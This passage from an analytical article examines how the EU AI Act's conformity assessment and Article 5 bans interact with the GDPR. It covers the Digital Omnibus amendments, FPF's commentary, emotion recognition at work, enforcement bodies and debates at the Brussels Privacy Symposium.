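The guide's table of assessment routes also wrongly groups vehicles and aircraft with toys and medical devices under Article 43(3), which makes the AI Act's requirements part of the assessment under the product's own safety law. Cars, aircraft, ships' equipment and railways are in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from most of the Act, including Article 43. AI in a car still goes through the approval process for cars, but the AI Act's requirements apply to it only when the EU writes them into vehicle law. This exemption already existed when the guide came out, and its current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up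 copy of the Act.

There is no sign that OneTrust's commercial interest caused these mistakes. The missing rule on profiling and the sandbox presumption both make the law look less demanding than it is, while a seller of compliance software would benefit if the law looked more demanding.

### How it differs from a data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for the data protection impact assessment, so the retailer must complete one before it starts using the hiring tool, while the vendor is responsible for the conformity assessment.

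The conformity assessment covers the tool as the vendor will supply it to customers in general, while the impact assessment covers what the retailer plans to do with applicants' data, including whether it needs to score them at all, how long it keeps the scores and whether anyone reviews the rejections. A well-documented tool could pass the conformity assessment and still be unlawful for a retailer to use without a good reason. If the impact assessment shows a high risk that the retailer cannot reduce, the retailer must consult the data protection authority before it starts, a step that has no equivalent in internal control.

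Serban and colleagues explain that a company must do both assessments if it is both provider and controller. The retailer would be in this position if it built the tool itself. A vendor that trains its model on applicants' CVs for its own purposes may also need an impact assessment for that use. The guide suggests, less convincingly, that an impact assessment is likely to form part of the declaration of conformity. The declaration needs only a statement of compliance with the GDPR, and a vendor can hardly vouch for how every customer will use applicants' data.

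The retailer's duty already applies, and the vendor's starts in December 2027. From then, a public employer using the tool would also have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights under Article 27 of the AI Act. Since the Omnibus, it can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment in that assessment.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The guide gives 2 August 2026 as the main start date and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union has moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and slow national authorities. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes the new dates, but in April 2026 the latest version of the guide on FPF's resource list was still the April 2025 edition.

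Several other amendments affect the procedure:

- Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may submit simplified technical documentation on a Commission form, which notified bodies must accept.
- The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.
- The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, will supervise a hiring tool if the same company or group developed both the tool and the general-purpose model behind it.
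- Machinery has moved to Section B of Annex I, alongside vehicles. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- Manufacturers that can assess their own products under another safety law, such as the one on toys, keep that option for products containing high-risk AI only if they apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements.

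Most of the guide's explanation of the procedure still holds, including the four steps and the accounts of internal control, the work of notified bodies and the declaration of conformity. The seven requirements also remain, although the Commission must specify by August 2027 where other product laws provide equal protection and can replace some of them. A company can still use the guide to plan its work, but should check the dates, the exceptions in Article 6(3) and the treatment of its product against the amended Act.

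A vendor should also check whether it needs an assessment yet. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market on the start date unless their design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit may keep selling identical ones without further certification. A vendor that first sells its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. If the tool is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030. Most software changes too often for a vendor to rely on this exemption for long, but it gives vendors a reason to delay major redesigns, including ones that would make a tool fairer.

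## Where the AI Act and the GDPR overlap: prohibited practices and the Brussels Privacy Symposium

A conformity assessment cannot make a use of AI lawful if Article 5 of the AI Act bans it. If the French retailer's hiring software also inferred excitement from applicants' faces, the retailer could not use that function, however well the vendor had documented it.

Article 5 originally contained eight bans. They cover:

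- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by biometric data to infer traits such as race or religion
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

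FPF's 2026 series has an introduction and seven posts on these bans. The posts compare the text of Article 5 with the GDPR and with guidelines that the Commission published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are the Commission's first official interpretation of the bans, but they do not bind courts.

### Which law prevails

The first post, FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, starts from the point that Article 5 bans practices, not technologies. A company may not sell or use an AI system for a listed purpose, but the same software can be legal for another. The guidelines therefore also apply the bans to general-purpose systems such as chatbots, and providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely" to behave in a prohibited way.

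FPF also relies on Article 2(7), under which the AI Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. It reads this as giving the GDPR priority, and rejects the view that the AI Act is a special law that overrides the GDPR as the general one. It criticises the guidelines for the weaker wording that the GDPR continues to apply "alongside" the Act.

Finally, FPF argues that the GDPR may permit something that Article 5 of the AI Act bans. Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. Data protection authorities have also allowed some facial recognition systems and have found correctable faults in emotion recognition systems. FPF asks which law would prevail if a banned practice met the GDPR's conditions, and finds no clear answer.

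The premises are mostly sound, but it does not follow that the two laws conflict. A use of data that the GDPR permits can still be illegal under other laws. Suppose a landlord scores tenants on their social behaviour and turns some away because of conduct that has nothing to do with renting. Even if every tenant had explicitly consented, Article 5 of the AI Act would still ban the scoring, and the landlord could obey both laws by not doing it. The laws would conflict only if the GDPR required something that Article 5 forbids, and FPF gives no example of that.

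On this reading, Article 2(7) still stops a company from using compliance with the AI Act as an excuse for breaching the GDPR, and it leaves individuals' rights and the authorities' powers intact. Article 5(8) supports the same reading, because it preserves prohibitions in other EU laws but does not mention permissions.

Like the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, leaves the GDPR unaffected. It also bans advertising based on profiling with sensitive data. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, which states that this ban applies even where the platform has a legal basis and a valid exception under the GDPR. According to the Board's report on the consultation, respondents welcomed its confirmation that the two laws have equal rank. The guidelines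 concern a different law and do not bind courts, but their reasoning is easy to apply to Article 5 of the AI Act.

FPF could make a stronger argument from Article 1(3) of the GDPR, which bars restrictions on the free movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds. A company might argue that Article 5 of the AI Act upsets the balance the GDPR had struck. However, the EU legislature made both laws and can add restrictions to its earlier rules. The bans also protect more than personal data, since the guidelines base them on equality, non-discrimination and children's rights as well.

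FPF also sees an inconsistency in how the guidelines treat in-house development. They count it as "putting into service", which Article 5 covers, although Article 2(8) exempts development before a system is put into service. The two can be reconciled if the ban applies only once a company starts using its own tool, though the guidelines could have made this clearer.

### Emotion recognition at work

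The sixth post, FPF's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, covers the ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education. The AI Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that the technology has a weak scientific basis and that workers and students have little power to refuse it. The only exceptions are for medical and safety purposes. Under the guidelines, these exceptions are narrow, and monitoring staff for stress or burnout does not qualify.

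The main GDPR precedent is a 2022 case about Budapest Bank, which used AI to detect emotions in the voices of customers and employees. Hungary's data protection authority found breaches of several GDPR principles, fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. For employees, it required a separate balancing of interests that took account of their subordinate position.

FPF treats cases like this as evidence that emotion recognition could be lawful under the GDPR if a company met the authority's conditions. The Hungarian decision supports this only weakly. The authority asked for a separate balancing test, which left open the possibility that some system might pass, but it told this bank to stop.

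Article 5 removes the balancing test for employees, so better notices or a more careful assessment cannot make the practice lawful. This prohibition does not cover the bank's customers. CMS cites the Commission's example of a call centre, which may use voice to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'.

| Use | Under the GDPR | Under Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anger in call centre employees' voices | Needs a legal basis; Hungary's authority ordered a bank to stop | Banned |
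| Detecting anger in customers' voices | Same rules; the Hungarian case covered customers too | Not banned, but high-risk |
| Inferring employees' moods from their emails | Needs a legal basis | Not banned, because text is not biometric data |
| Detecting fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents | Needs a legal basis, with stricter rules for health data | Not banned, because fatigue is a physical state |

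The GDPR is therefore still the main protection for customers and for written text. A bank that removed its employees' voices from the analysis might avoid the Article 5 prohibition but still have to defend the rest of the system to a data protection authority.

The two laws also define biometric data differently. Under the GDPR, data about a person's body or behaviour is biometric only if it allows or confirms unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition. The guidelines use the AI Act's definition for the ban, but FPF objects that, under recital 14 of the Act, the term should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR.

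This matters because software can detect anger in a voice without identifying the speaker. The Hungarian authority did not classify the voice data in the Budapest Bank case as biometric. If the GDPR's definition governed Article 5, the ban might not cover the kind of system that FPF regards as its precursor. The Commission has the better argument, since the legislature left the identification condition out of the definition, and a recital cannot restore it.

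FPF's argument about intentions is stronger. The AI Act defines emotion recognition systems as systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. Software that watched employees' faces on video calls to predict who would resign might therefore be legal. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions too. FPF also asks about tools that detect emotions only as a secondary function, such as meeting transcription software. The text quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* separately bans the "use" of AI to infer emotions, so an employer that switched the function on would probably break the law, whatever the software's main purpose.

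Scraping faces raises no such difficulty, because both laws lead to the same result. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, includes a tool that collects faces from social media into a database of several billion images. The example closely resembles Clearview AI, which European data protection authorities had already fined under the GDPR.

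### Who enforces Article 5

National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. FPF found that countries were dividing the work among several regulators.

Ireland published a draft law in February 2026 that would make the Central Bank responsible for the financial sector, the Workplace Relations Commission for emotion recognition at work, and the media regulator for some practices on online platforms. The data protection authority would be responsible for "certain parts" that the draft did not specify. FPF reports that France's data protection authority, the CNIL, is responsible for the bans on crime prediction, facial scraping, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and live identification. The audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection directorate handle manipulation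 and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

An employer that analysed its staff's emotions would therefore answer to the CNIL under both laws in France, but to two different bodies in Ireland. Dividing responsibility this way makes inconsistent decisions more likely, which is a more practical problem than which law prevails. FPF adds that EU treaties guarantee the independence of data protection authorities, which limits how far another regulator could direct their part of a case.

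According to FPF, no authority had announced any action under Article 5 of the AI Act by early 2026. There is no clear sign of a case since then.

Lawmakers have nevertheless extended the list of prohibited practices. The Commission's proposal for the AI part of the Digital Omnibus did not change Article 5, but political groups in the European Parliament and several governments wanted to ban intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The deal that Parliament and the Council reached in May 2026, after FPF had published its eight posts, included a ban on AI systems that produce such material and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. Here too, data protection law was used first, when Italy's Garante restricted the fake nude app Clothoff in 2025.

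### The Brussels Privacy Symposium

FPF and the Brussels Privacy Hub use their annual symposium to debate how these laws fit together. The one-day event consists of panels, short talks and workshops. FPF members attend free, while others pay €250 unless they get one of a limited number of free tickets for academics, civil society and public authorities. The organisers publish reports summarising what speakers said.

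At the October 2024 symposium, panelists discussing risk disagreed about how well impact assessments protect people's rights. Niels van Dijk of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that court judgments and guidelines had still not defined a "risk to rights". In his view, fundamental rights also check concentrations of power, and a list of harms to individuals can miss this role. Lorelien Hoet of Microsoft was more positive about data protection impact assessments, saying that pressure from regulators had made them more robust and that they already covered harm to human rights.

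Marcu and colleagues report that Maryant Fernández Pérez of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, criticised the AI Act's fundamental rights assessment for leaving out areas that matter to consumers. She also doubted that standards bodies could judge fundamental rights. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, was more satisfied, because the assessment had survived opposition and covered public authorities, banks and insurers. But she partly agreed about standards. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI that some companies treat as near-proof of compliance, does not cover fundamental rights.

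FPF's report on the October 2025 symposium describes a sharp disagreement over the right to have personal data erased from AI models. Theodore Christakis of the Université Grenoble Alpes criticised the Dutch authority for requiring developers to retrain a model after every erasure request, when filtering the model's output could also work. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, a digital rights group, said that technical impossibility never justifies non-compliance. She warned against treating data protection as a duty to try rather than a duty to achieve a result.

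Christakis has a practical point, since retraining a large model for each request would be expensive. But a filter only stops the model from displaying the data. That may be enough when users can reach the model only through the developer's website. If the developer publishes the model for download, anyone can remove the filter, and under the Board's opinion on AI models, what matters is whether someone could still extract the data.

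The same two speakers differed on enforcement. Christakis wanted the 27 national authorities to unite behind common positions. Lázaro Cabrera agreed that harmonisation mattered but credited individual authorities with starting the debate. She praised the Garante's decision against OpenAI for establishing that developers must identify a legal basis before they process personal data. The Court of Rome annulled that decision five months later because another authority had become competent, and did not rule on the legal-basis requirement.

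Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, blamed weak enforcement for most of the GDPR's problems. She said organisations had waited years for decisions in cross-border cases, while large companies could afford to delay or absorb fines. Stephan Geering of the education technology company Anthology faulted the AI Act instead. In his view, it places heavy duties on high-risk systems and minimal ones on the rest, which encourages companies to avoid the high-risk label and leaves products such as AI companions with too few safeguards.

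The tenth Brussels Privacy Symposium, "The Next Decade of Data Protection: Retreat or Reinvention?", took place on 13 October 2026. According to FPF's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2026*, the programme was to look at the conflicts and paths forward in technology policy ten years after the EU adopted the GDPR. By then, the EU was well into negotiations on amending it.

### The Digital Omnibus on the GDPR

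Commission officials gave little warning of how much they would propose to change the GDPR. At the 2025 symposium, Ana Gallego, the Commission's Director-General for Justice, said that simplification should address practical problems in applying the GDPR and leave its core principles unchanged. Her colleague Olivier Micol said that the debate had moved away from rewriting the law. About five weeks later, the Commission proposed substantial amendments in its Digital Omnibus.

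Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna raised two concerns about the bill in a January 2026 FPF essay, *2026: A Year at the Crossroads for Global Data Protection and Privacy*. The first is that it would end the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The GDPR applies the same rules to a paper file, a database and a language model, but the bill would add special rules for "AI systems". These would recognise a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop and run AI, and make it easier to use sensitive data.

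Her other concern is the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and sends the records to a research company without the key. Under the proposal, the records would not be personal data for the company if it had no means reasonably likely to identify the patients, even if a later recipient could identify them. Zanfir-Fortuna argues that the company could then share or publish the records without the GDPR applying to it. Because many countries copied the GDPR's definition, she expects a change to influence laws well beyond Europe.

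At the symposium, Micol defended the bill by saying that the Commission wanted targeted changes that would give companies "breathing space" without affecting fundamental rights. He noted that the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled that coded data is not always personal, and that the Board had accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis for AI training. On this view, the bill would largely write existing law into the GDPR. This is only partly convincing, because the Court's approach depends on the facts of each case, and Zanfir-Fortuna objects that a general rule in the definition would leave authorities little room to examine those facts.

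The Council, which represents the member states' governments, has rejected one of the two changes. It agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had opposed the new definition. According to the IAPP's account of their joint opinion, they argued that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

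The Council reversed its position on AI. In a compromise text of 15 April, it rejected the clause on legitimate interests, and Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that the Council had "definitively" ruled it out. Six months later the Council accepted a version of the clause, now called Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, summarises it as allowing companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many companies already do this, but the legal basis is contested.

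The Austrian campaign group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the clause "digital expropriation". noyb argues that it would presume that AI companies' interests outweigh people's rights, even for old chats and for people who never used the company's services. The Council added references to the right to object and to the duty to take protective measures, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway. noyb also complains that the Commission chose a fast-track procedure without a fundamental rights assessment.

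noyb is right that repeating existing duties adds no protection. Its claim that AI processing would become lawful automatically is less certain. The clause refers to Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which contains the usual balancing test, so an authority could argue that it must still weigh the two sides in each case. Companies would answer that the legislature had already done the weighing for AI, and if the clause passes in this form, courts will probably have to settle the matter.

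None of this is law yet. Parliament will probably adopt its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen, who cites Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that, and either of Zanfir-Fortuna's concerns could return in those talks.

### The joint guidelines

In its first post on prohibited practices, FPF suggested that the Board issue guidance on how the two laws interact. The Board was already preparing joint guidelines with the Commission. Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the Board, said in mid-2026 that the guidelines would cover transparency, risk assessment, accountability and bias detection, with concrete examples. They might also let a company combine its data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one document.

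In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia (2026) expected a draft of the guidelines soon and possibly a final version by the end of the year. The two bodies do not appear to have published the draft by early December. Pažereckaitė's list of topics does not include prohibited practices, so the guidelines may not answer FPF's question about which law prevails. They could help companies more by settling which definition of biometric data applies to the ban on emotion recognition.
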